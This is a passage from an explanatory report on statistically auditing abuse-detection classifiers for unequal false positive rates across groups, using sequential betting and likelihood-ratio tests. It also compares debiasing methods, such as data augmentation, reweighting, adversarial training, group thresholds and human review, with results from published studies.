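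Testing many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, calculates this risk for independent tests that each have a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is 39.7% with 20 tests and 92.0% with 100.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance level, α, by the number of tests, but continuous evaluation has no fixed number of tests. An evaluator could instead start at 2.5% and halve the level at each test, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5% however long the monitoring lasts. But by the tenth test the level would be below 0.005%, and the evaluator would miss all but the most obvious disparities.

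### The betting test

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that an evaluator can check after every new label. It imagines a gambler who suspects that the classifier is biased and starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the evaluator draws one harmless post from each group. Before seeing the classifier's decisions, the gambler chooses a stake, λ. The wealth then changes as follows, where a decision is 1 if the classifier flagged the post and 0 if it didn't:

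New wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (decision for B − decision for A)]

If both groups have the same false positive rate, the difference averages zero, so no method of choosing λ can make the gambler richer on average. If the rates differ, a gambler who bets in the right direction tends to grow richer. The evaluator raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% significance level.

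The guarantee comes from a theorem called Ville's inequality. A gambler who starts a fair game with a wealth of 1 and can never go below zero has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching 20 and end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5% limit therefore applies to all the evaluator's checks combined, even if the evaluator stops early because the results look bad.

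Suppose the true false positive rate is 1% for group A and 3% for group B, and the gambler sets λ to 0.5, which is close to the best stake.

| Result for a pair of posts | Probability | Wealth is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Only B's post flagged | 2.97% | 1.5 |
| Only A's post flagged | 0.97% | 0.5 |
| Both or neither flagged | 96.06% | 1 |

Wealth multiplies from round to round, so its logarithm adds. The logarithm grows by an average of 0.0297 × ln 1.5 + 0.0097 × ln 0.5, or about 0.0053, per pair. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 560 pairs on average, though the wait varies a great deal. By 770 pairs, the size of the fixed sample, the alarm will have sounded about three quarters of the time. At that point the betting test is slightly less powerful than the fixed test, but the evaluator can stop sooner when the evidence is strong and continue when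 it isn't.

### Learning the stake

In practice the gambler doesn't know the true rates and has to learn λ from the data. A poor choice of λ can hide a real disparity. If the rates were 1.0% and 1.2%, a gambler who kept λ at 0.5 would lose money over time, because the losses when only A's post is flagged would outweigh the gains. The best λ would be about 0.09, and even then the alarm would take about 33,000 pairs on average to go off.

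Chugg and colleagues start λ at zero and adjust it after each pair towards the stakes that would have earned more on the earlier pairs, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. A negative stake is a bet that group A has the higher rate, so the evaluator doesn't need to guess which group is worse off. They prove that the test will eventually detect any lasting gap. However, it takes time to find a good stake, and pairs with the same decision for both groups don't help. In the example, 96% of pairs are like this, so 560 is a best case.

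If the labelling budget runs out before the wealth reaches 20, the tester can make one final random draw to decide whether to raise an alarm. A wealth of 10, for instance, gives a 50% chance of an alarm. The chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%, but few platforms would want a random draw to determine whether they call their classifier biased.

### Uneven samples, drift and tolerated gaps

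Posts from different groups rarely arrive at the same rate. Chugg and colleagues wait until each group has at least one new post, then average the decisions for any group that has more than one. If nine of A's harmless posts arrive for each one of B's, the gambler bets on the difference between the decision on B's post and the average of the decisions on A's nine.

The test can also use inverse-probability weights when the evaluator samples some posts more heavily than others. The stakes must then be smaller, so that one heavily weighted post can't push the wealth below zero. Chugg and colleagues' bound on the average wait grows with the square of the largest weight. If some posts are five times rarer in the sample than on the platform, the bound is about 25 times as high as with equal weights.

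Drift doesn't invalidate the test, because the hypothesis is only that the two groups' false positive rates are equal at every moment. If an election doubles both rates, equal rates stay equal and the game remains fair. If a gap opens later and persists, the test will detect it. The test may miss a gap that opens and then closes, and an alarm doesn't show that the gap still exists.

Evaluators may also want to ignore very small gaps. To tolerate a gap of up to ε, the gambler splits the money between two games, one for each direction, and subtracts ε from the difference before betting. With each game's starting wealth rescaled to 1, the evaluator raises an alarm if either game reaches 2/α, which is 40 at the 5% level. Tolerance slows detection. With rates of 1% and 3% and a tolerance of one percentage point, the average wait rises from 560 to about 2,700 pairs, even with the best stake.

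The published version of this extension needs a correction because Chugg and colleagues let λ go negative in both games. A negative stake is a bet that the gap is smaller than the tolerance. A gambler could make money on that bet when the classifier is perfectly fair, and the test would then raise false alarms. Restricting λ to zero or above in each game restores the guarantee.

### What the experiments found

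Chugg and colleagues tried the test on credit, census and health insurance data, using models with gaps between groups of about 3, 9 and 6 percentage points. They compared it with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one. They repeated the permutation test on each new batch of data, with and without a correction for repeated checks.

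Without the correction, the permutation test raised far too many false alarms. In the few cases where it detected a real gap sooner than the betting test, its false alarm rate was above 50%. With the correction, it was usually slower than the betting test, which kept its false alarm rate within the chosen limit.

Another experiment used a fair model for 400 rounds and then replaced it with an unfair one. The betting test still outperformed the corrected permutation test, whose false alarm rate sometimes exceeded 10%, the highest limit set. Sampling people unevenly by region slowed the betting test, but it still beat permutation tests that used evenly sampled data.

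These results favour betting over repeated fixed tests, but the gaps were all larger than the two-point gap in the worked example. They are therefore weak evidence of how quickly betting would find a gap between false positive rates of 1.0% and 1.2%.

### Testing several groups together

With more than two groups, Chugg and colleagues compare each group with the next one on a list. Eight groups require seven games, and the evaluator raises an alarm if the wealth in any game reaches 7/α, which is 140 when α is 0.05. Raising the threshold from 20 to 140 lengthens the wait by only about 65%, because wealth grows exponentially. A bigger problem is that the order of the list affects how soon the evaluator raises an alarm, since adjacent groups may differ only slightly even if the first and last groups differ a lot.

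*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways to combine the evidence from several games. Averaging the wealths works well when only a few games show a problem. Multiplying them is much faster when most games do, but performs badly when only a few do, because the other games lower the product. In a simulation with 250 streams, multiplication raised an alarm in fewer than 50 steps when three quarters of the streams had a problem, but raised none in 1,000 steps when very few did. A balanced test, which averages the two combined wealths, came close to the better method in both situations.

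In moderation, the first situation resembles a classifier that fails on one group's slang, and the second a faulty update that affects many groups. Multiplication also requires the games to be independent, and they aren't if the evaluator compares every group with the same baseline posts. Averaging remains valid in that case. An alarm from a combined test shows only that at least one group differs, so the evaluator still has to find out which.

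Sometimes nobody knows in advance which groups to test. In a method by Zhou and colleagues, the auditor chooses groups during the audit, based on earlier results, and bets that the system performs below a set standard on them. In one experiment, they audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the auditor learned to concentrate on those with low accuracy. An evaluator of an abuse classifier could similarly follow up an unexpected cluster of errors around a new word. However, the method tests whether performance falls below a standard, not whether it differs between two groups.

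### A sequential likelihood-ratio audit

The betting test can raise an alarm, but it can't conclude that a classifier is fair enough. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, describe an audit that can reach either conclusion. After each query, it compares how well two explanations fit the data:

Λ = ln (best fit with a gap above the tolerance / best fit with a gap within the tolerance)

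The audit uses a tolerance of 5 percentage points. It finds a violation if Λ rises to 2.77 and compliance if Λ falls to −1.56. Otherwise it continues until it has used 4,000 queries or run out of data, and the result is then inconclusive. The two thresholds for Λ come from a classical test for simpler hypotheses, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim that they guarantee particular error rates here.

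The experiments tested models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and compared men with women. Depending on the experiment, the auditor saw only the model's decisions, its scores between 0 and 1, or its logits, the raw numbers it converts into scores. The table shows the most common result and the average number of queries over 20 runs for one model on each dataset. Here equal opportunity means that men and women who earn more than $50,000 are equally likely to get that prediction.

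| Dataset and criterion | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, statistical parity | 9.2 points | Violation, 2,349 | Violation, 2,157 | Violation, 708 |
| Adult, statistical parity | 17.2 points | Violation, 191 | Violation, 94 | Violation, 77 |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | Compliant, 2,711 | Compliant, 1,060 | Inconclusive, 3,329 |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | Inconclusive, 2,751 | Inconclusive, 2,757 | Inconclusive, 2,512 |

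Results near the tolerance were often inconclusive. In the last row, the decision-only audit found the violation in 20% of runs and was inconclusive in the other 80%. Wrong verdicts were rare, although the audit wrongly reported a violation in two of 20 runs for another model, whose true gap was under one point.

A fixed-sample test got the last case right every time, but the comparison is unfair because the test used all 3,362 eligible records. These were the audit's entire population, so the test calculated the gap exactly.

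Auditing with scores or logits reduced the number of queries needed for statistical parity, but not consistently for equal opportunity. These audits compared average scores or logits instead of decisions. A large gap in average scores needn't mean a large gap in wrongful flags, since most of the scores may be far below the threshold.

### Wrong labels and rare abuse

Neither the betting test of Chugg and colleagues nor this likelihood-ratio audit has been tested on abuse data. The nearest example is *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), which uses a betting test with a tolerance to compare the toxicity of two language models' replies. It tests for a change between model versions, not a gap between groups.

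Abuse data raises two problems that the credit and income data mostly avoid. The first is that the labels are often wrong, and Ville's inequality protects against bad luck, not bad labels. Suppose 1% of each group's posts are abusive, and a fair classifier flags 90% of the abusive posts and 1% of the harmless ones in both groups. Annotators label A's posts perfectly but mistake 30% of B's abusive posts for harmless because they don't know the slang. For every 10,000 posts by group B:

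| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,900 | 99 |
| Abusive but labelled harmless | 30 | 27 |
| All labelled harmless | 9,930 | 126 |

B's measured false positive rate is 1.27%, compared with 1% for A. With the best stake, the test would raise an alarm about this fair classifier after about 19,000 pairs on average. If group B wrote a tenth of the posts and the platform labelled 10,000 posts a day, that would take about three weeks. Collecting more data makes this false alarm more likely.

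Agarwal and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that errors can go undetected when a platform's classifier, appeal reviewers and auditors all misapply a policy in the same way.

The best protection against labelling errors is to have experts who know each group's language relabel a random sample. The evaluator can then estimate how far the errors could shift the measured gap and add that amount to the tolerance. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses betting methods to estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong, which lets auditors stop checking once the estimate is precise enough. An evaluator looking for bias would need a separate estimate for each group.

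The second problem is that abuse is rare, which matters most for false negative rates. With the best stake, the betting test needs about 150 pairs of abusive posts to tell a false negative rate of 10% from one of 20%. If 1% of posts are abusive, finding that many pairs means labelling about 15,000 random posts from each group. Sampling more heavily where misses are likely reduces the labelling, but the sampling weights then make the test slower to detect a difference.

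User reports could point to groups whose posts nobody is sampling. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a framework for identifying harm to groups from individual reports. As with appeals, people in some groups may be less likely to report.

### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance of zero rarely makes sense, because with enough labels the test will detect gaps too small to matter. But tolerances from other fields can be far too large. The 5-point tolerance in the income audit would allow a platform to flag 1% of one group's harmless posts and almost 6% of another's.

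The "four-fifths rule" in US employment law is even less suitable. It treats hiring as potentially discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If success means that a harmless post stays up, a classifier could flag 1% of one group's harmless posts and 20% of another's and still pass, since 80% is more than four fifths of 99%. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, 2025) add that fixed thresholds like this treat a group of 10 people the same as one of 10,000, and propose replacing them with significance tests. These tests account for chance, but someone still has to decide how large a real gap is acceptable.

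When false positive rates are low, it makes more sense to limit their ratio. To test whether B's rate is more than 1.5 times A's, the gambler in the betting test bets on B's decision minus 1.5 times A's, with a stake λ between 0 and 2/3. If the true ratio is 1.5 or less, the gambler can't profit on average. With rates of 1% for A and 3% for B, the test needs about 1,500 pairs at the best stake.

The platform should also consider how many people the gap affects. If a group writes a million harmless posts a day, a gap of 0.2 percentage points means 2,000 extra wrongful flags a day. That may be tolerable if a flag only sends a post to a reviewer, but not if it suspends an account. A small group shouldn't have a larger allowed gap just because its gap is harder to detect. The platform can instead pool data over a longer period and report that the evidence is weak.

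Someone outside the team being evaluated should set the tolerance before seeing the results. Agarwal and colleagues note that otherwise the company being measured controls almost everything that determines whether a check raises an alarm, including the sample size and how it defines each group. The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to declare a target in advance, so outsiders usually have nothing to test the published figures against.

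### Responding to an alarm

An alarm should start an investigation, not an automatic change to the classifier. The evaluator should first look for duplicates, because copies of one viral post can look like many independent errors. With λ at 0.5, eight wrongful flags in a row on group B's posts would raise the wealth from 1 to more than 25. Agarwal and colleagues compare successful appeals with a platform's error target, and they consider mismatched records the most likely cause of an alarm. They say their check can't be used as evidence about discrimination, but mismatched records can also cause an alarm in a bias audit, for example if the two groups' posts come from different weeks or different versions of the model.

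People who know the group's language should then relabel the posts. If the gap remains, the platform can stop removing the affected posts automatically and send them to reviewers while it looks for the cause. It should also review recent removals of the group's posts, since hundreds or thousands of pairs may have passed before the test raised an alarm.

After a repair, the evaluator can start a new game with a wealth of 1. Each new game has a 5% risk of a false alarm, so a platform that restarts the test after every monthly update could have up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It can keep the yearly risk to at most 5% by dividing the 5% among the year's games.

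If the test raises no alarm, the classifier may be fair or there may be too little data to tell. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting "no finding" separately from "uninformative", using a rule fixed before the data come in. For a bias audit, that rule could be based on the smallest gap that the test had an 80% chance of detecting. If a group has so few labelled posts that the test would probably miss even a threefold difference in false positive rates, the platform should report the result for that group as uninformative.

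## Experiments in reducing bias

A platform that finds a disparity can change the training data, the way the model learns, the rule that turns scores into decisions or, for a language model, the prompt. Any of these changes can reduce wrongful flags by lowering the scores of all posts by or about a group, but then more abusive posts get through. A better fix helps the model distinguish harmless posts from abusive ones, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds.

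### Changing the training data

Dixon and colleagues had found too few harmless comments containing words such as "gay" in their Wikipedia training data. For each affected term, they added harmless text containing it until the share of toxic examples with that term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be shorter. The added text came from Wikipedia articles, so nobody had to label it. In a check of 1,000 examples, 99.5% were harmless. They added 4,620 examples, less than 4% of the original training set.

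They also trained a control model with 4,620 random extracts from Wikipedia articles, to check that the choice of examples mattered and not just the extra data.

| Model | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Random additions | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
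| Targeted additions | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The targeted additions barely reduced overall performance. The main limitation is that someone has to list the affected terms in advance. Twitter's later version of this fix was much less effective, perhaps because many of the tweets it added were abusive.

Counterfactual augmentation copies existing posts and changes the group they name, so that the name alone no longer predicts the label. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* applied this to 2,649 posts that contained at least one of 85 Dutch group terms. One of its four methods swapped terms using a dictionary. Another kept only the swaps that GPT-2, a language model, rated at least as likely as the original sentence. For example, in a sentence telling Moroccans to go back to their country, "Turks" should be a more natural replacement than "Germans".

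Accuracy rose from 75% to between 77% and 79%, and the study reports that fairness improved on average. However, the retrained models recognised only 80% or 81% of offensive posts, down from 91% for the baseline model. They gained accuracy mainly by recognising more of the acceptable posts (81% to 84%, up from 72%). Some of the new sentences were ungrammatical or made no sense, such as one that told people to speak "Latina" instead of Dutch.

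Neither method corrects wrong labels. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried to correct them in the Founta dataset. They built on the finding that annotators judge African American English (AAE) less harshly when they know the dialect. They used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English, and if a classifier classified the translation as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

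After retraining, the false positive rate on AAE tweets fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, while F1 fell only from 92.3 to 91.6. The drop in F1 may not mean the classifier got worse, because the test labels had the same bias as the original training labels. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice, since GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label the tweets.

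### Reweighting and robust training

Ordinary training minimises the average error across all examples, so a small group has little influence on the model. Reweighting gives each example from a small group more weight:

Weight = total examples / (number of groups × examples in this group)

If 1,000 comments are split into four groups with equal total weight, each comment in a group of 10 has a weight of 25, and each comment in a group of 700 has a weight of about 0.36. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training to concentrate on the groups that the model handles worst. After each batch, it multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × the group's current loss), where loss measures how wrong the model is and η sets the speed of adjustment.

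In a May 2026 study, Surana compared both methods with ordinary training, using a small language model and 160,000 online comments. The groups were defined by both the identity mentioned and the label, so harmless comments about gay people formed one group and toxic comments about them formed another. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between a comment's score and the actual share of toxic comments at that score.

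| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC, comments about gay people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| BPSN AUC, comments about women | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 |
| BNSP AUC, comments about women | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| Calibration error, all comments | 1.3 points | 4.2 points | 13.4 points |
| Extra calibration error, comments about white people | 7.7 points | 23.2 points | 1.7 points |

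Both methods made harmless comments about a group less likely to outscore toxic background comments (those that mentioned no group), but they also lowered the scores of toxic comments about the group relative to harmless background comments. Reweighting didn't reliably equalise error rates. At a threshold of 0.5, it reduced the error-rate gap between comments about gay people and background comments from 16.5 to 12.6 percentage points, but increased the gap for comments about Black people from 16.7 to 22.8.

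Chance could account for much of the original model's poorer calibration on every identity group, which Surana treats as a hidden form of unfairness. The test set had only 276 comments about white people, divided into 15 score bands. With so few comments, even a perfectly calibrated model could show an average calibration gap of about 7 points. The large increase in the gap under reweighting is firmer evidence, because each model scored the same comments.

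Group DRO nearly equalised calibration between groups, but by making it poor for every group. This may not be a fair test of the method, because Surana kept training stable by using a very small η, which left 83% of the weight on comments that mentioned no identity.

Another approach, Google's MinDiff, penalises a model during training when its scores differ between groups. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) tested it on several Twitter datasets. On one of them, the classifiers trained with MinDiff had equal error rates for AAE and other tweets but were useless. Their false positive rate averaged 60% for both groups, apparently because six of the ten training runs produced a classifier that flagged every tweet and the other four produced one that flagged none.

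### Removing dialect signals, or learning them

Adversarial training tries to make a classifier ignore dialect. In the version that Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested, an encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier uses those numbers to predict abuse, and a second model, the adversary, uses them to guess the dialect. Training alternates between two steps:

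1. Train the adversary to guess the dialect as well as it can.
2. Adjust the encoder and the classifier to predict abuse while pushing the adversary's guesses towards 50:50.

When Xia and colleagues trained on the Founta dataset, the false positive rate for "abusive" on AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. On the Davidson dataset, the false positive rate for "offensive" rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. They attribute the rise to the test set, which had only 49 AAE tweets not labelled toxic. But the same model also did slightly worse on 20,000 other AAE tweets that they assumed were harmless, so the small test set doesn't fully explain the rise.

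The method also left much of the dialect information in place, since the adversary's accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 percentage points. Training for longer removed more of it but made abuse detection much less accurate.

In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) found little or no benefit from two adversarial methods until they gave both dialects the same mix of labels in the training data. The false positive rate for "abusive" on AAE tweets then fell from 10.7% to 8.6% with each method. The rate for "hateful" rose from 1.5% to 4.4% with one and 3.4% with the other.

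Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, took the opposite approach and taught a model to recognise AAE, so that it might learn to separate dialect from abuse. One encoder served several tasks in turn. Besides dialect, the model learned to predict whether a post was offensive, intentionally offensive or lewd, whether it targeted a group, and whether its author belonged to that group. These are the results for offensiveness:

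| Tasks learned | False positive rate, other text | False positive rate, AAE | Recall, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 19.0% | 37.2% | 91.8% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 19.3% | 35.4% | 93.8% |
| All five content tasks | 18.1% | 33.1% | 93.4% |
| All five content tasks and dialect | 18.9% | 35.3% | 93.5% |

Learning about dialect helped a model that otherwise learned only one task. But the model with the fewest false positives was trained on all five content tasks and not on dialect. Learning to answer related questions about the same post seems to have helped more than learning to recognise African American English (AAE). All three multitask versions wrongly flagged less AAE without missing more offensive posts, which few other fixes achieve. Even the best version still wrongly flagged AAE almost twice as often as other text.

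### Separate thresholds for groups

If one group's posts score too high, the operator can give that group a higher threshold without retraining the model. In the earlier example with sixteen invented scores, no single threshold worked for all the posts, but a threshold of 0.5 for background posts and 0.8 for posts that mention the group would classify all sixteen correctly.

Setting a separate threshold for each identity can fail to reduce bias on real scores. Surana searched for thresholds that would bring each identity's error rate as close as possible to the rate for comments mentioning no identity. The gap fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points for comments about white people, and it grew from 9.3 to 11.2 for comments about Muslims. Surana attributes this to some harmless comments having such high scores that no threshold could separate them from toxic ones. The thresholds may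 also have fitted chance patterns in the small samples used to choose them.

Thresholds based on the author's group raise legal problems. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, religion or sex. That rule doesn't cover moderation, but a platform that openly set thresholds by the author's race could face similar objections. EU data protection law also prohibits processing data that reveal someone's race, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

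Most platforms don't know these characteristics anyway. If they guessed them from dialect, group members who write in standard English would get no benefit, and abusers could imitate the dialect to get the higher threshold. Platforms could instead base thresholds on the group a post mentions, which doesn't require knowing the author's group, but a higher threshold for posts about Muslims also lets through more attacks on Muslims.

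### Abstention and human review

With abstention, the system leaves uncertain cases to a person. Surana defined confidence as the larger of the score and one minus the score, so scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both have a confidence of 0.9. The table shows results for the model trained in the ordinary way when it decides only the cases it is most confident about. The last three columns show how much higher each group's error rate is than the rate for comments that mention no identity.

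| Share decided automatically | Error rate, all comments | White people | Muslims | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | +19.9 points | +9.3 points | +3.6 points |
| 90% | 2.41% | +13.1 points | +2.2 points | +2.0 points |
| 80% | 1.26% | +13.5 points | +0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| 70% | 0.75% | +11.4 points | +3.7 points | +0.1 points |

Deferring 30% of comments cut the overall error rate by about 86%, but it cut the error rate for comments about white people by only about half, from roughly 24% to 12%. The model was confident in many of its remaining mistakes. For example, it gave a score of 0.88 to a comment condemning "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville", so a filter for uncertain cases was unlikely to catch it.

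Surana concludes that deferral helps ordinary content far more than content that mentions an identity. That fits the results for comments about white people, but the gaps for women and Muslims nearly closed at some levels of deferral. With Group DRO, the error rate among automatic decisions rose as the model deferred more cases, because its confidence no longer indicated whether it was right.

If a platform with 100,000 posts a day defers 10% of them, people must review 10,000 posts a day. Surana counted errors only among the automatic decisions, so the results leave out reviewers' mistakes. Reviewers who don't know a dialect or a reclaimed slur may make the same mistakes as the classifier.

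### Definitions, examples and context in prompts

Changing a prompt takes much less work than retraining, but its effects are hard to predict. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke 20 definitions of hate speech into 14 elements, such as the target, the possible consequences and whether hate can be implicit. They combined these into new definitions and tested them with three fairly small language models on three datasets. More detailed definitions reduced missed hate in some cases and mainly reduced wrongful flags in others. The effect was inconsistent across models and datasets, although detail tended to help with implicit hate.

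Melis and colleagues chose between definitions by overall F1, so their main results don't show whether a definition makes models treat groups more equally. The 2026 experiments that examined particular groups are discouraging. The definition that Wang and Song added did not close the gap for women, and it led one model to miss more hate against immigrants. *Policy Over Purpose* found that definitions of reclaimed slurs helped some models and harmed others.

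Giving models examples and information about a post's author has produced larger changes, though the best evidence comes from older models. In the experiment by Dorn and colleagues, doing both more than halved the rate of wrongful flags on posts by group members, but Mistral then missed most of the harmful ones. A platform could add examples to every prompt, but it rarely has reliable information about the author.

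### Whether the gains last on new data

A fix that works on held-back posts from the same dataset may fail on other data, so Zhou and colleagues tested their models on 12,000 other tweets, whose authors had reported their own race. Besides relabelling, they tried training only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to learn, since a model can often classify easy examples by shortcuts such as reacting to a swear word. For comparison, they trained another model on a random third.

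| Training data | False positive rate, AAE tweets in Founta | New tweets flagged, African American authors | New tweets flagged, white authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.60 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Relabelled | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Training on the hardest third appeared to reduce bias on the Founta tweets but increased the ratio on the new ones. Relabelling gave the lowest ratio, which supports Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that improving labels works better than automatic debiasing. The advantage was modest, however, since training on a random third, which wasn't meant to reduce bias, lowered the ratio almost as much. Because the new tweets had no toxicity labels, the ratio compares how often the models flagged tweets from each group, not error rates.

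Surana's original model had an AUC of 0.940 on comments like those in its training data but 0.564 on HateXplain, which is little better than guessing. Part of the drop comes from a change of definition, because Surana counted HateXplain posts labelled merely offensive as harmless.

### Fewer wrongful flags, more missed abuse

If a method for reducing bias doesn't change how the classifier ranks a group's posts, it can flag fewer harmless posts only by missing more abusive ones. This seems to be roughly what happened with reweighting and Group DRO, since Surana found that the AUC within each group didn't improve.

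The largest trade-off appeared when Halevy and colleagues gave AAE its own classifier. A general model scored every tweet first. If it flagged a tweet that a dialect model identified as AAE, a classifier trained on AAE made the final decision. On a combined hate speech dataset, the false positive rate for AAE tweets fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the false negative rate rose from 52.4% to 79.5%. The test set had roughly 560 AAE tweets labelled harmless and 50 labelled hateful, so the system wrongly flagged about 15 fewer harmless tweets but missed about 13 more hateful ones. The trade-off was much smaller on the Davidson and Founta datasets, where the false positive rate for AAE fell by 4.6 percentage points and the false negative rate rose by at most 1.5. However, each of those test sets had fewer than 20 AAE tweets labelled harmless.

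Halevy and colleagues argue that many of the extra misses weren't mistakes, because annotators had wrongly labelled harmless AAE as abusive. They reread ten AAE tweets that their system had apparently missed in one run and judged five harmless, three toxic and two unclear. This partly supports their argument, but the three toxic tweets show that the system can also let real abuse through. One attacked a Haitian person and told them to kill themselves. The dialect model had misclassified it as AAE, and the specialised classifier, which was meant to protect Black authors, then labelled it harmless.

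In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Sun, Kim and colleagues tested for a trade-off between wrongful flags, measured by the author's group, and missed hate, measured by the target's group. They altered word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older models use to represent words, to remove stereotyped associations. The more aggressive method tended to increase missed hate against women, Black people and Asian people. Most of these changes weren't statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence of a trade-off.

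The trade-off isn't inevitable, since the multitask models caught more offensive posts in AAE while wrongly flagging fewer harmless ones. The examples that Dixon and colleagues added also improved the ranking of template sentences. The false negative equality difference fell too, but it measures only how much the miss rate varies between terms, so it could fall even if the model missed more abuse about every group.

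### Repairs tested in deployment

Researchers have tested most of these repairs only on public datasets, but Beutel and colleagues developed their training penalty for a classifier that Google was using in a product. Twitter tested its added examples on a model that was scoring live tweets, but fairness barely improved. Jigsaw greatly improved how Perspective ranked template sentences containing "homosexual". *Lost in Moderation* audited Perspective and still found that LGBTQIA+ terms raised its scores.

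A platform can test a repaired model on live posts before relying on it by running it alongside the old one. People need to label only the posts that the two models classify differently, because the repair changed nothing for the rest. If the models differ on 200 of a group's 10,000 posts, those 200 labels are enough to show how many wrongful flags the repair removed, how many it added and how much more abuse it missed.
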